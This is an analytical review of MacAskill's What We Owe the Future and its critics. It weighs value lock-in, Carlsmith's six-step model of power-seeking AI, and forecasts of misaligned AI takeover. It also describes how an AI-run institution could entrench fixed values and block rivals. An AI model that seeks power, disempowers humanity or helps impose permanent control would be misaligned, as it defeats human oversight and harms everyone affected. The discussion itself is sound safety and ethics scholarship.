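Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assembly adopts a rule that improves the world by 10 units of value a year for 1,000 years. If the assembly had not acted, someone else would have introduced the same rule a century later. The assembly is therefore responsible for only 100 of the 1,000 years, so contingency is 0.1 and the value of its decision is 10 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1,000 units.

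Now suppose the assembly can use AI to enforce the rule for a million years, and that if it hesitates, a rival will enforce a different rule for just as long. If the assembly didn't act, nobody would introduce the better rule later, so contingency rises to 1.

| Invented example | Ordinary rule | Locked-in rule |
|---|---|---|
| Significance | 10 units a year | 10 units a year |
| Persistence | 1,000 years | 1,000,000 years |
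| Contingency | 0.1 | 1 |
| Value of the decision | 1,000 units | 10,000,000 units |

The locked-in rule is worth 10,000 times as much, although it does no more good in any single year. Persistence accounts for a factor of 1,000, and contingency accounts for the remaining factor of ten because lock-in removes the people who would otherwise have put things right. AI therefore matters a great deal under this framework, even though it isn't one of the framework's terms.

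MacAskill warns against simply multiplying the averages when the quantities are uncertain. If the assembly gives each column a 50 per cent chance, the expected value of its decision is just over 5 million units. Multiplying the average persistence by the average contingency gives only about 2.75 million, because it ignores that the long-lasting case is also the highly contingent one. He doubts that this matters much for the book's purposes, which seems fair when the uncertainties are as large as a factor of a thousand. A bigger limitation is that the framework estimates only how important a change would be, not how easily anyone could bring it about.

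### Abolition, Confucianism and molten glass

In the introduction, MacAskill compares history to molten glass. Society is still soft enough to take many forms, but one day it may harden and become "much harder to change". The glass could also shatter, he adds in the passage, which is quoted in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Schliesser, 2022). The image therefore allows for catastrophe as well as lock-in, though most of it is about what form a surviving society takes.

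MacAskill relies mainly on the abolition of slavery as evidence that the shape of the future is still open. If slavery was bound to end once it stopped paying, the abolitionists would deserve little credit. The historian Eric Williams gave the best-known version of this explanation, and MacAskill's notes collect evidence against it, showing that slavery was still profitable when Britain gave it up. British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–1806, just before Britain abolished its slave trade. In the four years after emancipation in the 1830s, British consumers paid 48 per cent more for sugar than in the last four years of slavery, and taxpayers also gave the planters £20 million in compensation.

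MacAskill traces the campaign back to a few early activists, most of them Quakers. The most memorable is Benjamin Lay, who staged a protest with a bladder of blood in Burlington, New Jersey. John Woolman, later an important abolitionist, was probably there.

It is hard to say how different history might have been without the abolitionists. MacAskill imagines rerunning history a hundred times. He thinks it more likely than not that in somewhere between ten and ninety of the reruns, at least 1 per cent of people would still live in slavery at today's level of technology. He relies on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown for the view that the British campaign was not inevitable. Brown had once called the campaign an accident, but he withdrew the word when MacAskill spoke to him, because the campaign had many causes.

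MacAskill's main example of persistence is Confucianism, which began as one of several schools in ancient China. The Qin dynasty favored the thinkers later called Legalists, and it burned books and executed scholars. Confucians did not do especially well under the early Han emperors either. One had to fight a boar in a pigpen after telling the empress dowager that a Daoist classic was "the saying of a menial." Even Emperor Wu, whom older histories credit with making Confucianism the state doctrine, employed only six Confucian officials in half a century. Under Emperor Xuan, who reigned for 25 years, twelve reached leading positions. Confucianism then remained the philosophy of Chinese government for well over a thousand years.

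The case shows that a state can maintain an official doctrine for a very long time, and that it may not be obvious beforehand which doctrine will win. It is weaker evidence that the values themselves stayed the same. The notes describe how the early Han court used Confucian ritual to cover Legalist policies, so a doctrine's name and ceremonies can outlast some of its content.

An earlier draft of What We Owe the Future included more evidence of this kind, drawn from persistence studies, a field in which economists look for the lasting effects of events such as the slave trade. After others criticised the field's methods, MacAskill commissioned a quantitative review of some key papers and decided he wasn't confident enough in the findings to use them. This was to his credit, but it leaves the historical part of his argument resting on a few well-chosen cases. None of them lasted for anything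 like a million years, so his argument for persistence on that scale depends on AGI.

### Why AGI could make values permanent

Doctrines change partly because the people who hold them die, and their successors understand them differently. Software doesn't have to age, and anyone can copy it exactly. MacAskill points out that people can still play the version of *Pong* that Atari released in 1977. An AGI with fixed values could last in the same way, and it could also act on those values.

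MacAskill thinks AGI could also greatly speed up technological progress. He takes the idea of an intelligence explosion from the mathematician I. J. Good, who described it in the 1960s, and supports it with economic models in which growth accelerates once AI can replace human workers. Whether growth would accelerate depends on how easily AI can substitute for whatever else production needs, and on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in August 2022, MacAskill said that such rapid progress could concentrate enormous power in a single company, country or the AI systems themselves. He was therefore already writing in 2022 about an intelligence explosion as one way somebody could get into a position to lock in their values.

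For the engineering, the book's notes refer readers to *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023). MacAskill cites a 2022 version, and Forethought released the document in October 2023. *AGI and Lock-in* begins with how to store values accurately. A written constitution gives little guidance on situations its drafters didn't foresee, whereas a stored mind can give an opinion on them. The mind might be a detailed emulation of a human brain, or an AGI designed to judge new cases in a certain way. Digital error correction could keep the copy free of mistakes for millions or even billions of years. With copies in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate effort could destroy them all.

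The next requirement is an institution that acts on the stored values. Rulers have always had to work through people who also care about their own safety, status and families. AGI could do every job the institution needs, from research to policing, and its designers could test each system in thousands of simulated emergencies before relying on it. They might also learn to read a system's thoughts directly. The institution could pursue almost any goal. Finnveden and colleagues' examples are guaranteeing democratic decisions, banning certain weapons and permanently revering a particular religion.

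Even if the original values are stored perfectly, working systems can drift away from them. An AGI has to keep learning about the world, and if its values are spread through many habits of thought, as human values seem to be, new experiences could change them. The institution could reload the original, as in MacAskill's example of the constitution. It could also brief several fresh copies in different ways and let them argue, and reset systems often for routine work.

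The institution could also let many systems vote. To take invented numbers, if eleven systems each misjudge one case in ten and their mistakes are independent, a majority will be wrong only about three times in 10,000. But voting doesn't correct a flaw that all the systems share. For cases where the systems disagree in ways nobody can resolve, or where thinking too hard makes them doubt the original principles, the document's answer is that a cautious institution could avoid whatever raises the doubts and, in the extreme, stop philosophical progress altogether. It could stop technological progress too, but it might then be unable to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

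The institution must also survive attacks and accidents. Finnveden and his colleagues suppose that it already has unchallenged military and economic dominance, so it could watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or escaping into space. Natural disasters that threaten a whole civilisation are rare, and most would do their damage by filling the air with dust and blocking the sun. A well-prepared AI civilisation with other energy sources could survive that. They think the institution might still be destroyed by more powerful aliens, the eventual exhaustion of usable energy or a physical event that disrupts the whole universe.

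The argument assumes that AGI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, though it needn't be superintelligent. It also assumes that somebody solves alignment, which Finnveden and his colleagues expect to be possible with enough time and effort. Their claim that the institution could last millions of years further assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and let it defend itself. They argue only that lock-in would be feasible, not that it is likely. Perhaps hardly anyone would want an institution they could never change.

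If there are moral truths that any sufficiently reflective mind would discover, that would undermine part of the claim. Institutions that kept thinking about ethics might then end up with similar values wherever they started, and only those that refused to think about it would stay different.

The assumption about alignment connects lock-in to takeover. If people fail to solve alignment but keep building more capable systems, the authors expect that misaligned AI systems could end up running the world, instead of ordinary human politics continuing. The argument about what humans could do with obedient AI therefore leads back to Bostrom's problem if the systems might not obey.

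MacAskill advises keeping society open to change for as long as possible, so that many moral views can compete and people can go on learning. The review *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill* observes that openness is itself a value, often a controversial one, which later generations might regret. Finnveden and his colleagues add that liberal democracy may need some kind of stability to survive in the long run. An open society that never protects its openness could lose it to a rival willing to entrench its own values.

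### "AI and Entrenchment" before "AI Takeover"

The order of the AI sections fits MacAskill's main concern. "AI and Entrenchment", which begins on page 83, is mostly about the dangers of AI systems that do what somebody wants. "AI Takeover" follows a few pages later. In the online notes, about five of the chapter's more than ninety entries concern takeover and alignment. This count is a crude measure, since the chapter also covers a lot of Chinese history, but MacAskill described AI takeover as only a small part of the book.

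MacAskill addresses the arguments for takeover in his notes. He repeats the point about instrumental convergence with an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who suggested that a program built to solve a famous mathematical problem might take over all of Earth's resources to make more powerful computers. He also refers readers to Bostrom and to several more recent books. But he classifies the danger in an unusual way. Lifland (2022), in *My take on What We Owe the Future*, quotes a passage from page 87 where MacAskill calls it a mistake to bundle takeover with other extinction risks. Some takeovers would leave humans alive, and in any case what is at stake is "not whether civilisation continues but which civilisation continues".

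This makes takeover a question about the quality of the future, because MacAskill is assessing the next million years and wants to know what the AI civilisation would be like. The framing would be odd for someone worried about human survival, who would care about a takeover that killed everyone because of the deaths. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the AI civilisation's goals might have no moral value, and that the loss could be permanent. But in his notes he also considers a society of AIs that reason about ethics and remain open to changing their minds, and says he feels "clueless" about whether it would be better or worse than a world tied to human values.

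Lifland thought MacAskill's order misplaced the emphasis, because nobody yet knew how to align an AGI. The order makes more sense if one expects alignment to succeed, as MacAskill seems to have done, judging by his numbers.

### The credences in endnote 2.22

MacAskill doesn't often attach probabilities to his claims in the main text. He collects them in endnote 2.22, on page 274, and warns that he will probably disagree with several of them by the time the book comes out.

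| Claim | MacAskill's credence |
|---|---|
| Growth slows towards stagnation this century | 35% |
| Growth becomes faster than exponential this century | 30% |
| Growth continues at about its present rate this century | 25% |
| A global catastrophe kills billions this century | 10% |
| Misaligned AI takes control of civilisation this century | about 3% |
| Civilisation ends for another reason this century | 0.1–1% |
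| Values lock in this century | over 10% |
| Values lock in at some time, if civilisation doesn't end first | over 80% |

The probabilities of the four outcomes for the world economy add up to 100 per cent, and the other events can overlap with these outcomes. Lock-in, as MacAskill uses the word here, does not require a single set of values to prevail. He mentions AI as a possible cause of faster-than-exponential growth. Even if AI caused all such growth, his estimates would make that outcome slightly less likely than a gradual end to growth. Lifland and other forecasters soon disputed both his 3 per cent estimate for takeover and his 35 per cent estimate for stagnation.

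MacAskill estimates that the expected value of civilisation's continuing is less than 1 per cent of the value of the best future we could feasibly achieve. He concludes that trajectory changes have over a hundred times the potential upside of work to keep civilisation from ending, which he calls civilisational safeguarding.

If the best feasible future is worth 100, an average surviving future is worth at most 1. Saving civilisation from certain destruction would therefore gain at most 1, while turning an average future into the best one would gain at least 99. Preventing a certain AI takeover would also gain at most 1, if a civilisation of misaligned AIs would be worth nothing. Eliminating the whole 3 per cent risk of takeover would then add at most 0.03 in expected value, about as much as shifting 0.03 percentage points of probability from an average future to the best one.

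Ord would get a very different answer. MacAskill reports that Ord sees roughly a fifty-fifty chance of something close to the best future if humanity avoids major catastrophe over the next few centuries. If one counts the other half as worthless, a surviving future is worth about 50 to Ord. Eliminating the 10 per cent risk he assigns to unaligned AI would then add 5, more than 160 times as much as on MacAskill's figures. Their disagreement over AI risk accounts for a factor of only about three, and the remaining factor of fifty comes from how good they expect the future to be if humans keep control of it. MacAskill calls this the biggest difference between them, and both thought the question needed far more research.

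A large potential upside may still be hard for a donor to achieve. MacAskill admits that people often know better how to make progress on safeguarding civilisation than on changing its trajectory. The estimate of less than 1 per cent is also a judgement with no calculation behind it, so basing a whole budget on it would be risky.

### What MacAskill thought people should do

In the endnote, MacAskill is more positive about building up resources for use in later decades than about acting at once, because people still don't understand many things that could overturn their priorities. His example of acting at once is work on AI policy that would matter only if AGI came soon. He would rather build a movement of careful, altruistic people who are trying to find out what is best.

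This preference came partly from his view of timelines. He told 80,000 Hours that around 2017 a few people he respected had argued for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI within five years. He looked into their arguments and was not convinced, but the questions they raised led him towards writing the book. By the time of the interview the five years had passed without human-level AI, which presumably left him no less cautious.

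MacAskill also favours actions that look good from many points of view, even if a simple calculation ranks something else higher. These include developing clean energy, leaving fossil fuels in the ground, building bunkers and preventing war between great powers. Preventing war matters for AI because countries take more reckless risks during a war or an arms race, such as developing AI too quickly. He thought that most of the risk facing civilisation came from scenarios involving a hot or cold war between great powers. His estimate of the risk of AI takeover therefore depends partly on the political situation, not just on the chance of a technical accident.

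He still treated AI as a major topic for longtermists. In the interview, after describing work on pandemics, he called AI the other big focus "by far". The Bookseller's *William MacAskill on influencing the lives of future generations* reports him as saying that the use of AI for totalitarian ends was perhaps longtermism's most pressing concern at the time. He also says in endnote 2.22 that he is much more concerned about the lock-in of bad human values than about takeover.

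### Why he led with longtermism

Alexander had argued that people would worry about AI even without a philosophy of the long-run future, because AI might kill them. MacAskill replied in 2022 by listing reasons for introducing people to longtermism instead, but said both ideas deserved more recognition and the best choice would depend on the audience.

Some of the reasons were about what the public would accept. He cited tests by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism, in which messages about existential risk and about longtermism did similarly well with educated members of the public. The three most successful messages mentioned pandemics, unspecified threats or a good future for our children's children. The term "existential risk" did worse than "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk".

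These tests provide little evidence about AI because none of the messages was specifically about it. When Rethink asked how much the government should prepare for various dangers, AI came last out of about ten, but MacAskill doubted that this showed much. He got a stronger impression from Twitter and conversations, where a lot of people seemed to hate the idea of AI risk and to regard it as a preoccupation of the technology industry or a doomsday cult.

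MacAskill's other reasons did not depend on public opinion of the subject. He preferred to promote goals rather than means, since the best means can change when the world does. He recalled campaigns that told people to eat less meat for their health, which may have led them to replace beef with chicken and so eat many more animals. Similarly, people who came to longtermism only because of AI might not know what to do if AI progress slowed. They might also hear that AI was about to transform the world, decide that the benefits to themselves outweighed a small risk of misalignment, and try to speed up its development. He wanted to spread ideas he was unlikely to abandon within ten years, and he was more confident that future people matter than in any forecast about technology.

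He also worried that a message about existential risk would leave out the case in which people solve alignment and then use AI to lock in poor values. He thought a large share of the future's expected value would be lost this way. His preferred introduction was a more palatable way to talk about takeover, and it also covered the lock-in of poor values, which worried him more.

In the interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, put to MacAskill a version of Alexander's argument, that if the chance of human extinction within a lifetime is 10 per cent or more, nobody needs to care about distant generations to treat it as an emergency. MacAskill agreed that reducing the risk was well worth doing for the next century's sake alone. But effective altruists look for the best thing to do, and on his own numbers he didn't think the benefits to the next century were enough to make it the top priority. He put the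 chance of an AI takeover at 3 per cent and the chance that a takeover would involve killing people at 50 per cent, which comes to about 1.5 per cent, compared with the roughly 20 per cent chance he gave himself of dying of cancer.

Yet in the reply to Alexander he also wrote that most people working on existential risk, himself included, thought that "the large majority of the risk comes from AI". His estimates in the book are consistent with this. In endnote 2.22 he puts takeover at about 3 per cent and every other way for civilisation to end at between 0.1 and 1 per cent in total, so takeover makes up between 75 and 97 per cent of the sum. But he gives no such figure in the section on takeover, so a reader who skipped the endnotes could easily finish the book without learning that he considered AI by far the largest of these threats.

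## The critical reviews, 2022–2023

Several of the strongest critics of MacAskill's treatment of AI were longtermists. They accepted that future people matter and that AI might well determine how those people live, but thought he worried about the wrong danger. Reviewers outside the movement more often doubted that anyone alive today can do much about the distant future, with or without AI.

### Lifland's estimate of the risk of takeover

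Lifland gave misaligned AI takeover this century a 35 per cent chance, compared with MacAskill's 3 per cent. In *My take on What We Owe the Future*, which he published within weeks of the book, he was 90 per cent confident that MacAskill's figure was too low. Nobody can check such a claim, so he explained it as the chance that a large group of sensible forecasters and experts would settle on a higher number if they could pause time and think about the existing evidence for a thousand years.

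Lifland's main source was *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith breaks an AI catastrophe into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming that all the earlier ones have happened. The steps concern what he calls APS systems, which outperform humans at tasks that help to gain power, make plans and act on them, and understand the world well enough for those plans to work against people. Carlsmith considered the period to 2070, and Lifland extended it to 2100.

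| Step | Lifland's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 85% | 68% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but look attractive | 75% | 51% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 90% | 46% |
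| They permanently disempower all of humanity | 80% | 37% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 35% |

Lifland first published a total of 40 per cent, then found that he had multiplied the six numbers wrongly.

For the date, he relied partly on Cotra's report, which gave a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2100 even if developers needed as much computation as evolution used on every animal in history. He treated that figure as a soft lower bound. On alignment, he compared people trying to control a far more capable system to a child who has to hire an adult to run a company. He thought dangerous failures would come in groups, because if alignment is hard for one developer, it is probably hard for others. He also thought it unlikely that a system able to do a trillion dollars of damage would be unable to go further. He kept the fifth step at 80 per cent because an early disaster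 might alert people to the danger, or killing everyone might turn out to be very hard.

The steps' probabilities are multiplied together, so halving any one of them halves the result. If a reader thinks alignment will probably prove manageable and lowers that step from 75 to 40 per cent, the total falls to about 19 per cent. If she also lowers disempowerment to 40 per cent, the total falls to about 9 per cent, even though she disagrees with Lifland about only two steps and considers neither far-fetched.

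Carlsmith originally put his own total at 5 per cent, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent. Two reviewers of his report gave much higher totals for the same period. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, gave 65 per cent, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave at least 77 per cent. Small differences at each step can produce these large gaps. If all six steps were equally likely, about 56 per cent for each would produce MacAskill's 3 per cent, 61 per cent would produce Carlsmith's original total, 84 per cent would produce Lifland's, and 96 per cent would produce Soares's.

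MacAskill's estimate was therefore not far from the original conclusion of the report Lifland considered the best analysis available. Lifland got a higher number from his own inputs and the reviews he found most convincing, those by Soares and Kokotajlo. MacAskill had said in a forum comment that he liked Ben Garfinkel's more sceptical review.

Kokotajlo's complaint that Carlsmith was too reluctant to be confident about anything helps to explain the gap. It had once been hard to predict whether aircraft carriers would beat battleships, but it would have been silly in 1960 to conclude from this that nobody could be sure computers would have military uses. Hedging a little at each of the six steps produces a low overall probability even if several of the steps are nearly certain. On the other hand, a vivid story can make every step look likelier than it is. Lifland admitted that further thought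 could move his estimate to anywhere between 10 and 90 per cent.

Timelines explain only part of Lifland's disagreement with MacAskill. Lifland inferred from MacAskill's endnote that MacAskill gave transformative AI about a 33 per cent chance by 2100. Replacing Lifland's 80 per cent with 33 per cent in the first row of the table lowers his total to about 14 per cent, still almost five times MacAskill's. On these figures, MacAskill expected takeover in about 9 per cent of the cases where transformative AI arrives, and Lifland in about 44 per cent. A commenter told MacAskill that his estimate might put him in contention for a prize from the FTX Future Fund, which MacAskill advised. The fund was inviting arguments that the risk was below 7 per cent if AGI arrived by 2070.

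### The Samotsvety forecasts

Lifland expected the other forecasters in Samotsvety, a group he helped start, to be very sceptical of Carlsmith's report, but almost all of them put the chance of disempowerment by 2070 at 5 per cent or more. When readers of his review asked for numbers, Samotsvety (2022) published forecasts from eleven members. Lifland also calculated separate results for the five who had not been highly engaged effective altruists before joining.

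| Question | All eleven | The five | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100* | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100* | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

*Assuming that no other catastrophe comes first.

To combine the forecasts, Lifland dropped the highest and the lowest and took the geometric mean of the odds. For example, if the three remaining forecasts were 5, 25 and 60 per cent, the odds would be about 0.05, 0.33 and 1.5. Multiplying these, taking the cube root and converting the result back into a probability gives 23 per cent, while a simple average of the forecasts gives 30 per cent. The method keeps one very high forecast from raising the result too much.

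The five outsiders thought transformative AI slightly more likely than the full group of eleven did, but their probability of takeover was little more than half the group's. Dividing the probability of takeover by the probability of transformative AI gives a rough chance of takeover once transformative AI exists, about 16 per cent for the five and 31 per cent for all eleven. So this disagreement, too, is mostly about what happens after transformative AI arrives.

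Lifland compared this 31 per cent with the group's 38 per cent for any existential catastrophe from AI. He concluded that takeover accounts for roughly four fifths of the overall risk, the share Future Matters gave in its summary. The remaining fifth covers every other way AI could cause an existential catastrophe, presumably including the lock-in of bad human values. MacAskill, by contrast, had worried more about lock-in than about takeover.

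The forecasts are not independent support for Lifland's 35 per cent. He was a member of the group and ran the survey, most members had read or at least skimmed Carlsmith's report, and some had joined through social connections with effective altruists. Only about five members had any expertise in AI. The group didn't publish its reasons because members didn't have time to write them up.

Other forecasters gave much lower numbers. A reader of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, which reports results from a forecasting tournament on existential risk, compared Samotsvety's 25 per cent for takeover with the tournament's 2.13 per cent for an AI catastrophe by 2100. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which excludes a bloodless takeover but includes a terrible accident that humanity survives. This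 difference in wording seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. More probably, good general forecasters disagree about AI by a factor of several, depending on who they are and what they have read.

### Stagnation

Lifland's other numerical objection was to MacAskill's 35 per cent chance that economic growth slows towards stagnation this century. Lifland put the chance at 5 per cent. Five Samotsvety forecasters, including Lifland, gave estimates between 1 and 10 per cent, with an aggregate of 5 per cent.

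Much of this difference also comes from AI. Lifland's forecast of an 80 per cent chance of transformative AI leaves at most a 20 per cent chance of stagnation. MacAskill's figures imply that growth would stagnate in about half of the futures without transformative AI, while Lifland's imply about a quarter. Combining Lifland's forecast for AI with MacAskill's for everything else would give about a 10 per cent chance of stagnation.

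For those other futures, he argued that a country facing stagnation would probably try human cloning or genetic enhancement, since success could make it a world power. He also doubted that research productivity had fallen as much as MacAskill believed. Research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800 without speeding up measured productivity growth, but the measures miss much of the value of the internet. New fields can also open up easy discoveries, as deep learning had recently done.

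Schliesser, a philosopher far less sympathetic to longtermism, had a related complaint about the economics. MacAskill relied on models by the economist Chad Jones in which a falling population produces fewer ideas and growth eventually stops. Jones had warned that his results were not a forecast, partly because AI might keep up the supply of ideas. Schliesser thought MacAskill's strong interest in AI might come more from these models than from the values of Silicon Valley donors, since machines that can do research look like the obvious solution to a coming shortage of researchers.

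The disagreement about stagnation affects whether people should want AI sooner. MacAskill wrote that he didn't know whether speeding up AI development would be good, since faster progress might prevent stagnation. His estimates imply a serious danger either way. Lifland was confident that speeding it up would be bad, and his estimates give hardly any reason to hurry.

### What newcomers would learn from the book

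Lifland also argued that readers would come away with the wrong idea of what longtermists worked on, and might have no preference between reducing AI risk, speeding up clean energy and maintaining technological progress. He himself had missed MacAskill's AI forecast, which was in the endnotes, until someone who read a draft of the review pointed it out.

He predicted that about a quarter of those who came to effective altruism through the book would feel "bait-and-switched" when they talked to an adviser at 80,000 Hours or went to a student group and found that most people there considered AI the biggest longtermist priority. He was partly describing his own experience. He had joined after reading *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's earlier book on effective giving, and was surprised by how much people talked about AI at his first conference. But he stayed, so his case is not strong evidence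 that others would leave.

MacAskill said he was too overloaded to answer Lifland's review in full. In other comments, which Lifland quotes, he explained that he wrote most of the book for readers who think it crazy to try to improve the long-run future at all. He said that deciding what should come first would take several more books, and that the answer might change within a few years. A version for effective altruists, he added, would have had many more numbers and "a lot more on AI".

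This explains the choice but doesn't quite answer the criticism, because Lifland was worried about outsiders who would later become insiders. Some commenters were more sympathetic to MacAskill. One suggested that a book for a broad audience could make politicians more receptive to proposals about AI when it mattered. Another agreed that longtermists should be open about their priorities but thought precise figures could do harm, since people had already become too attached to Ord's estimate of 1 in 6. Lifland replied that people should instead get used to treating such figures as provisional.

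Lifland was less confident about MacAskill's view of how good the future would be if civilisation survived. He gave humanity about a 15 per cent chance of reaching the best possible future if it avoided catastrophe, much lower than Ord's 50 per cent. If that best future is worth 100 and every other future is worthless, removing Lifland's 35 per cent risk of takeover would add about 5 in expected value. On MacAskill's figures, preventing takeover would add at most 0.03. Lifland's higher probability of takeover accounts for a factor of 12 in the difference, and his higher chance of the best future for a factor of at least 15. If MacAskill had accepted the 35 per cent but kept his other estimates, he would still have valued preventing takeover at no more than 0.35.

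### Piper on when values matter

The practical consequences of this disagreement are clearest in Piper's *Asterisk* review of *What We Owe The Future*, which shares the book's title. She asked when it would make sense to change people's values for the sake of the distant future. She thought it clearly would if people might build superintelligent machines that go on steering civilisation by whatever values their makers happened to hold. If values don't lock in like this, later generations can change them again, and she saw little longtermist reason to work on them now.

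Even if AI does transform the world, it may not make present values important. Piper argued that current training methods give AI systems goals that nobody directly programmed and nobody knows how to read or evaluate. If people still can't set a system's goals when it becomes powerful enough to take over, it will hardly matter whether they would have chosen good ones. She thought this failure was more likely than MacAskill's scenario, in which people know how to set the goals and choose badly. So she wanted longtermists to make sure there was a future before they worked on improving humanity's values.

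MacAskill could reasonably reply to Piper that the values of the people who build AI also affect how carefully they build it, so a more cautious or less competitive society might also be better at preventing takeover. But this argument would support work on particular attitudes in governments and AI companies much more than work on the broad moral progress that MacAskill had in mind.

Piper also objected more generally to MacAskill's evidence. The abolitionists and the American founders show that people can change the course of history, but MacAskill didn't estimate how many people with similar ambitions had failed. She pointed out that France alone had gone through several governments around the time of the American founding. Even in the present, charities struggle to tell whether their programmes work. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, had studied deworming tablets for children for more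 than ten years and had narrowed its uncertainty only a little. In the *Washington Post*, the columnist Christine Emba found "more than a whiff of selective rigor" in the book, and Piper agreed. She thought MacAskill checked his facts almost fanatically but was often satisfied with showing that influence on the distant future was possible.

Piper admitted that preventing extinction is also hard, but people can develop better protective equipment or test wastewater for new diseases and find out fairly soon whether these measures work. Her argument applies less well to AI than to pandemics, because nobody in 2022 had a test that could show whether a future superintelligence would be safe.

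### What Alexander found missing

In his Astral Codex Ten review, Alexander wanted to know what people should do with the idea of lock-in. He observed that slavery came to America gradually and that a few court decisions in the 1600s might have stopped it or made it much less severe, whereas ending it two centuries later took a civil war. He asked which issues were at a similarly early stage now, and complained that MacAskill didn't offer much beyond "something something AI".

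His own example was octopus farming. Octopuses seem to be unusually intelligent, and the industry had only just started and was probably still too small to put up much resistance to a ban. The example has nothing to do with AI, however, and a ban would count as a longtermist achievement only if something later made it permanent. Alexander wrote only briefly about what that might be. If only dictators had AI, they might build surveillance states that nobody could overthrow, whereas dictatorship might become impossible if everyone had it. Or the AI systems might themselves rule, in which case a lot would depend on how well people had designed them. MacAskill discussed the surveillance state and the AI rulers in more detail, but he too had trouble finding something an ordinary reader could do about them.

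Alexander's larger question was whether longtermism changes anyone's priorities. He had raised it four months before the book came out, in *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"* (Alexander, 2022), and Lifland had replied with rough calculations that counted only people and animals alive now. On those estimates, work on AI risk did about as much good per dollar as work on animal welfare, so AI risk was clearly the higher priority only if future people also counted. Future Matters also reported an argument from Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, that each additional dollar spent on reducing existential risk would probably achieve less as funding grew. Alexander was not persuaded, because animal welfare was the only close competitor and many people don't care much about animals.

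The disputed calculation depends heavily on how likely AI takeover is and how soon it might happen. Higher estimates strengthen Alexander's case for worrying about AI without thinking about the distant future. MacAskill answered that he wanted to promote a goal he was sure of instead of a forecast he might abandon, which makes most sense to someone whose estimates are low.

### Hanson and Schliesser on lock-in

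Hanson agreed with most of the book, but in a post on Overcoming Bias on the day of publication, he argued that MacAskill used "lock-in" for two unrelated processes, conquest and competition. In the first, an immortal power with stable values might take over the world and forbid any change. In the second, many groups might compete for so long that whichever values spread best would become almost universal, without anyone having imposed them.

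The remedies conflict. Keeping power divided would help prevent conquest, but MacAskill also wanted to restrain competition, for example with international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. He hoped humanity might spend centuries in what he called the long reflection, a safe and stable period for working out what a good society would be. Hanson argued that any authority strong enough to enforce all this could also lock in its own values.

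MacAskill had noticed part of the problem. He wrote of a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to make some institutions permanent to stop worse values from becoming permanent. But describing the paradox doesn't show how to keep a protective institution from deciding that its own values are the ones worth protecting.

Hanson was also sceptical about conquest. He found a world of competing immortals easy to imagine, since biologists until recently thought of individual bacteria as immortal, and bacteria compete. He thought the only scenario that might lead to conquest was Bostrom's, where a single AI races ahead of everyone else, and he had long considered it unlikely. MacAskill had written that slower takeovers by many AI systems were also possible, but according to Hanson he didn't show how they would end with one set of values in charge. *AGI and Lock-in* partly explains how a dominant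 power could keep its values stable, but it assumes that the power already dominates the world, so it doesn't answer Hanson's question about how any power would come to do so.

He added that even a conqueror of Earth would probably meet aliens in about a billion years, so its rule could not last forever. This point has little bearing on a book about the next million years.

Schliesser attacked the claim that history moves from "early plasticity" to "later rigidity". In the third of his posts on the book, he complained that MacAskill had no measure of how open to change a society is and little evidence that ours is unusually open. MacAskill had also written that the modern world was becoming homogeneous, which suggests that it is already growing rigid. A society that is rigid today could still become far more rigid later, so neither observation refutes lock-in by AI. But if values are already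 hard to change, reformers have less to gain by hurrying.

Schliesser drew another objection from MacAskill's favourite historical comparison, China's Hundred Schools of Thought. They flourished during the Warring States period, and he suggested that so many ideas could thrive because no empire controlled the whole country. People who want to preserve moral variety should therefore study the institutions that prevent empires. He thought MacAskill largely ignored institutions and treated technology as if it were bound to make values more uniform. MacAskill used writing as an example of a technology that helped ideas last, but Schliesser pointed out that it also let people record and spread a far wider range of ideas.

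Schliesser then quoted the condition in *AGI and Lock-in* that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up the permanent institution together. He found this utopian because it would require near world peace, during a worsening climate crisis, among countries that agreed on little else. But lock-in could also come through conquest, which MacAskill had written might well be the most likely route, and Hanson's objection applies to conquest. To answer both reviews, a defender of lock-in must explain either why rival powers would agree to something permanent or how one of them could defeat all the others. A very fast intelligence explosion would make conquest more plausible. MacAskill described such an explosion in the book, but his case didn't depend on one.

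### Plant and the general reviews

Plant's charge that the appeal to AGI was special pleading was one of four objections. He also argued that MacAskill's conclusion doesn't follow from his three premises. Philosophers matter, there could be many of them and we could make their lives go better, but it doesn't follow that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. Plant wanted MacAskill to compare future people with some other priority, such as global poverty, which MacAskill never did in the book. The second premise, that there could be many future people, must be meant to show why they are a priority, since they may vastly outnumber philosophers. But their number supports that conclusion only if people today can predictably affect a large share of them, and Plant thought they couldn't.

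Plant objected that MacAskill himself had argued elsewhere that the present is probably not the hinge of history. The point is fair, though the book doesn't depend on the hinge claim. Plant also wrote that longtermism looked "dangerously like altruism for megalomaniacs", and he suspected wishful thinking, since people would love to believe that they can alter all of history.

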